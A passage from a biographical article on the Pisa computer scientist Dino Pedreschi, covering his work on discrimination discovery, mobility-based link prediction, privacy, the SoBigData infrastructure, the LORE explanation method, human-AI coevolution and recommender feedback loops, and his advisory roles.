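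On real data, the correction also lowered some estimates of discrimination and raised others. In data on 48,842 people's incomes, the simple difference often overstated discrimination against women. In crime data on 1,994 communities, it understated discrimination against those with a Black majority. This only partly answers the objection, because the method corrects only for characteristics in the data, and an expert has to choose among them. A bad choice can hide discrimination. For instance, correcting for income would remove the effect of any discrimination that had already lowered women's pay.

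### Boston and the study of social networks

Pedreschi spent 2009–10 as a visiting professor at Northeastern University in Boston, in the network scientist Albert-László Barabási's laboratory. There he studied whether people's movements can be used to predict who will get to know whom. He published the results in *Human Mobility, Social Ties, and Link Prediction* (2011), written with Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song, Giannotti and Barabási.

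They had the call records of about 6 million mobile phone users in an unnamed country, and concentrated on 50,000 of the most active over 14 weeks in 2007. Each record listed the caller, the person called, the time and the phone mast. The task was to use the first nine weeks of data to predict which pairs who had not phoned each other in that time would do so in the last five.

For each pair, the researchers measured closeness in the phone network, for example by the number of contacts the two shared, and how similar their movements were. One movement measure was the chance that both would appear at the same mast, and another required them to be there within the same hour. Pairs who were closer in the network tended to move more similarly. Wang and colleagues call the link strong, although the correlations between their two main movement measures and the network measures were only 0.19 to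 0.31, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

New contacts are very rare. Among 34,034 connected users there were about 579 million pairs with no previous call, and only 12,484 of them phoned each other in the last five weeks. A program that always predicted "no call" would be right 99.998% of the time. The researchers therefore looked at precision (the share of predicted contacts that occurred) and recall (the share of new contacts that were predicted).

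In the broadest test, which included all the new contacts and 51 million of the other pairs, the best program had a precision of about 30%, more than 1,500 times better than guessing. But the test left out about nine-tenths of the pairs who never called each other, and precision fell as the researchers added more of them.

The results were much better for pairs who already had a contact in common and scored highly on both network closeness and shared places. For these pairs, a decision tree predicted 310 new contacts, of which 228 occurred, a precision of 73.5%. There were 345 new contacts in all, so the recall was 66.1%. A tree built the same way from network measures alone had a precision of only 36.2% and a recall of 6.1%. Movement data clearly improved the predictions, but the high figures apply to a small, promising group of pairs, not to phone users in general.

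The data show a person's position only when that person makes a call, so a meeting between two friends goes unrecorded if neither phones anyone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that very active users in a single country may not be typical. A confidentiality agreement kept them from sharing the data for others to check.

Pedreschi continued to combine data mining with network science. In 2012 he, Michele Coscia, Giulio Rossetti and Giannotti published DEMON, a method for finding communities in a network. It looks for groups among each person's contacts and merges those that overlap, so one person can belong to several communities, such as family and colleagues. In another 2012 study, Pedreschi, Salvatore Rinzivillo and colleagues treated areas of a territory as points in a network and the trips between them as links. Areas with many trips among them formed clusters, which could suggest better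 administrative boundaries.

In a 2015 paper, Pedreschi, Luca Pappalardo, Filippo Simini, Rinzivillo, Giannotti and Barabási divided people into "returners" and "explorers". Trips between a few regular places largely determine how far returners typically travel. Explorers range more widely, and a few favourite places do not account for the distances they cover. Both groups appeared in phone and GPS data. Existing models of human movement could not explain the split, so the researchers developed new ones that could. They also found that the two groups play different parts in how things such as diseases spread.

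### Privacy

The Boston study had shown that people's movements can reveal their friendships, and it included a warning that this was a new problem for privacy. Pedreschi had already been working on privacy for some years. In August 2007 Giannotti and Pedreschi (2007) signed the preface to a book on mobility, data mining and privacy.

Even with names removed, a published pattern about a large group can expose one person. Suppose a hospital reports that 80 patient records have property A and that 79 of them also have B. Each number covers many patients, but subtracting one from the other shows that exactly one patient has A without B. Anyone who can identify that patient, perhaps from their age and village, learns something the hospital never meant to publish. Association rules can leak the same information, since "A, therefore B" with 79 cases and a confidence of 98.75% implies the same two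 numbers.

One of the lab's privacy methods was for companies that hire an outside firm to mine their sales data. In 2013, Giannotti, Laks Lakshmanan, Monreale, Pedreschi and Hui Wang proposed that the company disguise the products and add fake transactions before handing over the data. Each product then looks the same as at least k − 1 others, where k sets the level of protection. The outside firm can still find the patterns, but only the company can recover the correct results. For movement data, Monreale, Pedreschi and colleagues replaced exact positions with larger areas, chosen so that analysts could still group similar journeys.

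Amato and colleagues call this approach privacy by design, a term Ann Cavoukian introduced in the 1990s. It means building privacy protection into an analysis from the start, with a particular use of the data in mind. Some detail is always lost, so the approach works only if the remaining data are good enough for that use.

Pedreschi received a Google Research Award for the work on privacy. The university dates it to 2008–2009 and the KDD Lab to 2009.

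### SoBigData

Most researchers have no access to data of this kind, which usually belong to companies. Amato and colleagues complain that firms use the data mainly for advertising and profiling, or worse, for surveillance, and that science lacks a large open system for working with them. Their answer was SoBigData, a European research infrastructure for social mining funded under the EU's Horizon 2020 programme. A 2022 biography names Pedreschi as one of its founders.

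The plan was to give researchers data, software and computing power in one place, with ethical safeguards. They work in virtual research environments, online workspaces for a particular project or community. Members can share files, run analyses on remote computers and add their own algorithms. The system records how it produced each result, so others can repeat the work. Amato and colleagues compare the whole system to a "secure digital wind-tunnel" for studying society.

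The workspaces run on gCube, software that the Pisa groups had developed for research in many fields. By about 2017 gCube supported more than 70 workspaces, with over 3,100 returning users in 44 countries, but these figures include many communities besides SoBigData. The intended users also included researchers from political science, economics and the humanities. In 2021 Pappalardo, Valerio Grossi and Pedreschi introduced a special journal issue on the project's themes, with papers on cities, migration and the law and ethics of social data.

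In 2017 the University of Pisa awarded Pedreschi its Ordine del Cherubino. By then he sat on the big data commission of ISTAT, Italy's national statistics office.

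## Explainable AI, policy work and present positions, 2018–2026

In the discrimination studies, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini had searched records of past decisions for unfair patterns. From 2018 they worked with Riccardo Guidotti, Anna Monreale and Giannotti on the related problem of finding out why a program made a particular decision. Many such programs are black box models, whose inner workings users cannot see or follow. Researchers in explainable AI try to give people understandable reasons for these models' decisions.

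The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, promises people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that seriously affect them. In *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems* (2019), Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues warned that without technology to produce explanations, this right would either have no practical effect or outlaw many AI systems. Giannotti won an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council for this work.

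### Explaining one decision

The group's best-developed method is LORE, short for "local rule-based explanations". Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues introduced it in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), and the journal version followed in 2019. LORE shares with other methods the idea that the boundary between a model's "grant" and "deny" decisions may be very complicated overall but is probably simple near any one case. It requires no access to the model's code or training data, only the ability to run the model on as many cases as needed.

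*Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making* (2019), by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, uses the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car, whose loan application a model has refused. LORE makes many copies of this applicant, then swaps values between pairs of copies and changes others at random. An age of 25 might become 27, or an income of 800 might become 1,000. It keeps the best results and repeats the process for ten rounds. One run favours close matches to the real applicant whom the model also refuses, and another favours close matches whom it accepts. The result is a balanced set of similar applicants on either side of the model's dividing line between refusal and acceptance.

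LORE then fits a small decision tree to the model's decisions on these neighbours:

```
age 25 or under
    clerk:     income up to 900 → deny;   above 900 → grant
    employer:  age up to 17 → deny;       above 17 → grant
age over 25
    income up to 1,500:  no car → deny;   car → grant
    income above 1,500:  grant
```

The clerk's path through the tree is the reason for the refusal: being 25 or under, working as a clerk, and having an income of 900 or less. To find what would have changed the decision, LORE checks every path that ends in "grant" and counts the conditions the clerk fails on each.

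| Path to a loan | What the clerk would have to change |
|---|---|
| 25 or under, clerk, income above 900 | income |
| Over 17 and up to 25, employer | job |
| Over 25, income up to 1,500, car | age and car |
| Over 25, income above 1,500 | age and income |

It keeps the paths with the fewest changes, so the clerk learns that either an income above 900 or being an employer would have been enough. Such "what if" rules are called counterfactuals.

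Explanations of this kind can also expose discrimination. In an example from COMPAS, a data set on offenders' risk of committing further crimes, the model gave a high risk rating to a Black person under 40 who had reoffended before. According to the counterfactuals, the rating would have been lower if the person had been over 40, or white. A judge who saw this would have good reason to distrust the model.

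Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three data sets and three types of model. They compared it with LIME, a well-known method that gives each attribute a weight instead of producing a rule. LORE's tree matched the model's decision on the case in question more often than LIME did in six of the nine combinations, and clearly less often in one. The counterfactuals were less dependable. When the researchers made the suggested changes and asked the model again, it reversed its decision in 87% of the COMPAS cases but only 78% of the German credit cases. More than one in five of those bank customers would have followed the advice for nothing. (A rival method did much worse on the credit data, at 31%.)

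The 2019 position paper proposed merging many explanations of single cases into a simple account of the whole model. Pedreschi and colleagues argued that this should usually be possible, because a model has probably overfitted its training data if every two similar cases need completely different explanations. In 2021 Mattia Setzu, Guidotti, Monreale, Turini, Pedreschi and Giannotti published GLocalX, a method for deriving global explanations from local ones.

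### The stability problem

An explanation from LORE or LIME describes a simple stand-in for the model, which may behave differently from the model. The explanation also depends on randomly generated neighbours, so the same applicant may get different reasons from one run to the next. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey, lists both among LIME's main problems and adds that a user who sees the reasons change cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

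LORE was also unstable and could use different attributes each time it explained the same case. In the 2019 tests, the researchers ran it ten times on each case and compared the attributes that appeared in the rules. The average overlap was between 0.69 and 0.87, depending on the data and the model, where 1 means identical sets.

*Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) introduced a new version of the method to address this. The paper appeared online in 2022 and in a journal issue two years later. The new version generates five sets of neighbours instead of one, fits a tree to each and merges the trees into one, so an accident in one set has less effect on the result. Users can also mark characteristics that a person cannot change. In a variant of the loan example, a young man could get the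 loan if he had a higher income or were a woman. Once the user marks sex as fixed, only the higher income remains as an option. Before the program presents a changed applicant as an example, it checks that the model would grant that applicant the loan.

The researchers tried the new version on 13 data sets, including images and texts. The table gives average instability, where lower is better, and its two rows use different scales. SHAP is another widely used method that scores attributes.

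| | LIME | SHAP | LORE, 2019 | LORE, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between similar cases | 0.787 | 0.608 | 0.123 | 0.073 |
| Between runs on the same case | 0.159 | 0.017 | 0.259 | 0.107 |

When run repeatedly on the same case, the old LORE was less consistent than LIME, and the new one is more consistent. SHAP was still the most consistent, which Guidotti and colleagues attribute partly to their setting it up with a single reference case for comparison.

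The new rules are more stable and cover more of the neighbouring cases (74%, up from 49%), but they match the model's output in only 77% of the cases they cover, down from 99%. Producing an explanation also took more than five minutes on average, though the researchers had not optimised the software for speed. The invented neighbours can still be unrealistic because the program ignores links between attributes such as age and education.

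The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raises a more basic objection, arguing for building models that people can understand from the start. Guidotti and colleagues call this approach very promising but still at an early stage, and reply that opaque systems are already in use and need explaining now.

By 2026 LORE was one of many methods of its type, and *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) still describes the problem it addressed, variation between runs, as a weakness of methods that sample around a case. Guidotti has continued the work on counterfactual rules with other researchers, as in Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues (2025), *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification*. Pedreschi's own recent papers on dblp include another explanation method (2025) and work with Daphne Lenders and others on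 models that decline to decide some cases, so that a person can take over. TANGO, a European project with 21 partners and 8 million euros that began in 2023, also studies this kind of cooperation. The lab's page at the CNR institute, ISTI-CNR's *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining (KDD)*, lists TANGO among its projects.

### Human-AI coevolution

LORE explains a single decision to one person. In the 2020s Pedreschi turned increasingly to the effects of millions of people using the same algorithms every day. In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) proposed a new field to study these effects, between AI and the science of complex systems. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2025. Its 17 authors include Giannotti, Barabási and Emanuele Ferragina of Sciences Po in Paris.

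The paper is mainly about recommenders, algorithms that suggest products, posts, contacts or routes. Companies train recommenders on people's choices. The recommenders' suggestions then influence what people choose next, and those choices are used in the next round of training. Librarians and advertisers also influenced people's choices, but they had no detailed record of every suggestion and response, and they could not be retrained within hours.

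The paper discusses a simulation by Ensign and colleagues that shows how such a loop can go wrong. A program sends police to the districts where it predicts the most crime. Officers find more crime where there are more officers, and their reports lead the program to send even more of them to the same places. After a while, its estimates of crime no longer match the historical record. Ensign and colleagues also found that a fairly simple change fixes this, by making further patrols in a district less likely as reports from it come in.

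Loops can also set the interests of individuals against those of everyone together. For example, a main road might always take 20 minutes, while a side street takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 drivers who use it. With 500 drivers on the side street, each saves five minutes. A navigation app designed to find the best route for each user will keep recommending the side street until 1,000 drivers are there and the trip takes 20 minutes. Nobody then saves any time, and the people who live on the side street have 1,000 cars outside. Something similar happened in 2017 in Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, when Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers from crowded highways through its narrow streets and residents could not get out of their driveways.

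The Pisa researchers have studied this effect in simulations of Italian cities. Cornacchia, Mauro and colleagues (2022), in *How routing strategies impact urban emissions*, found that CO2 emissions were highest when either all vehicles or none followed a navigation app. Emissions were lower when about half did and the other drivers' routes included some randomness. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, then simulated Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS data and the routes that leading navigation services recommend. As more drivers followed the advice, traffic and emissions concentrated on fewer roads. When all drivers followed it, routes were up to 14% less diverse than when none did. The services reduced CO2 emissions when they had few users, but beyond a certain share of users the reduction shrank, disappeared or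 became an increase. That share differed between cities and between services. Measurements on real roads would be needed to confirm these simulated results.

The evidence on other kinds of recommender is thinner and more mixed. Cho and colleagues found that YouTube recommendations can add to political polarisation, but mainly through users' existing preferences. Pedreschi and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have examined the whole feedback loop. Researchers can usually see what people chose, but not what the platform had recommended or when the company retrained its system.

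They therefore want data that record the recommendation, the response and the retraining over time. They suggest that platforms open interfaces through which outside scientists can run controlled experiments, and that governments encourage companies to assess the effects of these loops, as they already do for pollution and the side effects of drugs. A few large companies own the recommenders and tune them for profit. The paper calls for political action to spread ownership of these "means of recommendation", a phrase adapted from Marx, among many smaller firms and society at large.

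The paper does not explain how governments would do this, and its example gives some reason for doubt. Drivers in Leonia were following several apps, and a dozen small services that each recommended the fastest route could have filled the same streets. For traffic, at least, what a recommender is designed to optimize seems to matter more than who owns it.

Çögenli (2026), in *Socioduality*, distinguishes coevolution, which happens slowly and involves whole societies, from single conversations in which a person and an AI system respond to each other. Çögenli also cites experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2025) in which people adopted the bias in an AI system's judgements, and the bias grew with repeated interaction. These results support one half of the loop, the influence of AI on people. In December 2025 the CNR institute announced a 1.4 million euro grant for a project called City–AI Coevolution.

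### Generative AI and detection tools

In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi and his colleagues treat generative AI as another case of the feedback loop. Language models learn from web text, a growing share of which comes from language models. Studies cited in the paper found that a model trained further on such output loses variety and drifts towards the average. Pedreschi and his colleagues expect this to become more common. They see more standard language as a possible benefit and the loss of diversity as a harm, and call for research on how to balance the two.

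"Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release" (2023) proposed that companies be required to supply a way of recognising a model's output before releasing the model to the public. Such tools could also help with the training problem, since developers who can recognise machine-written text can leave it out of their data. The lead author was Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington, and Pedreschi was second of twelve authors, who also included the prominent AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. In 2024 a larger group, again led by Knott and Pedreschi, published a paper on new obligations for media and technology companies.

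### Advisory posts

Knott and Pedreschi had already worked together for the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative on responsible AI. In 2021 they and nine others wrote a report for it proposing a method for studying how social media recommenders affect users. A biography from Pisa's Internet Festival in 2022 names Pedreschi as the Italian member of the partnership's working group on responsible AI. He also belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and a Council of Europe panel on the use of AI in law. In May 2020 the European Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection asked him for a study of how AI affects online platforms and marketplaces.

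During the Covid-19 epidemic, Pedreschi coordinated the "Big Data & AI for Policy" group in the Italian government's data task force. The lab's research on movement became relevant, and in 2020 he and many co-authors published papers that used mobile phone data to study the national lockdown and the link between people's movements and the spread of the virus. He also signed a joint appeal to give citizens more data and more control over it so that they could help contain the epidemic.

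Pedreschi was scientific director for "societal-aware AI" in Humane-AI-Net, a European network of laboratories working on human-centred AI. The network helped fund *Human-AI Coevolution*, as did the human-centred AI branch of FAIR, Italy's national AI research programme, in which the lab takes part. He directed the Data Science PhD at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa from 2017 until at least 2022. An undated page of Reimagine Europa lists him as its chief data scientist.

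### Positions in late 2026

Pedreschi remains a full professor at the University of Pisa. The university's *Data Mining A.A. 2026/27* (2026) lists him and Guidotti as teachers of the introductory data mining course, with lectures from 30 September. Pedreschi's topics that autumn included the KDD process and decision trees. Guidotti is listed as the only teacher of the advanced course, which covers explainability.

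Sources differ on who leads the Pisa KDD Lab. The university's profile and the 2022 biography describe Pedreschi as its co-leader, and the profile names Giannotti as the other. The author biographies in the 2019 LORE paper say that Giannotti leads it and call Pedreschi and Turini co-founders. (They also date its founding to 1994, five years before the earliest known dated record.) ISTI-CNR names Mirco Nanni as head and lists Giannotti as a research associate, but its list of staff and associates does not include Pedreschi.

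The most likely explanation is that Nanni heads the CNR's half of a joint lab. Giannotti was a research director at the CNR in 2019 but had moved to the Scuola Normale by 2022, which would have left the leadership of that half open. Pedreschi has always belonged to the university's half. "Co-leader" would then refer to the scientific leadership he and Giannotti shared across both institutions. The pages that use the term are undated or several years old. The 2026/27 course page still lists the KDD Lab as Pedreschi's affiliation.
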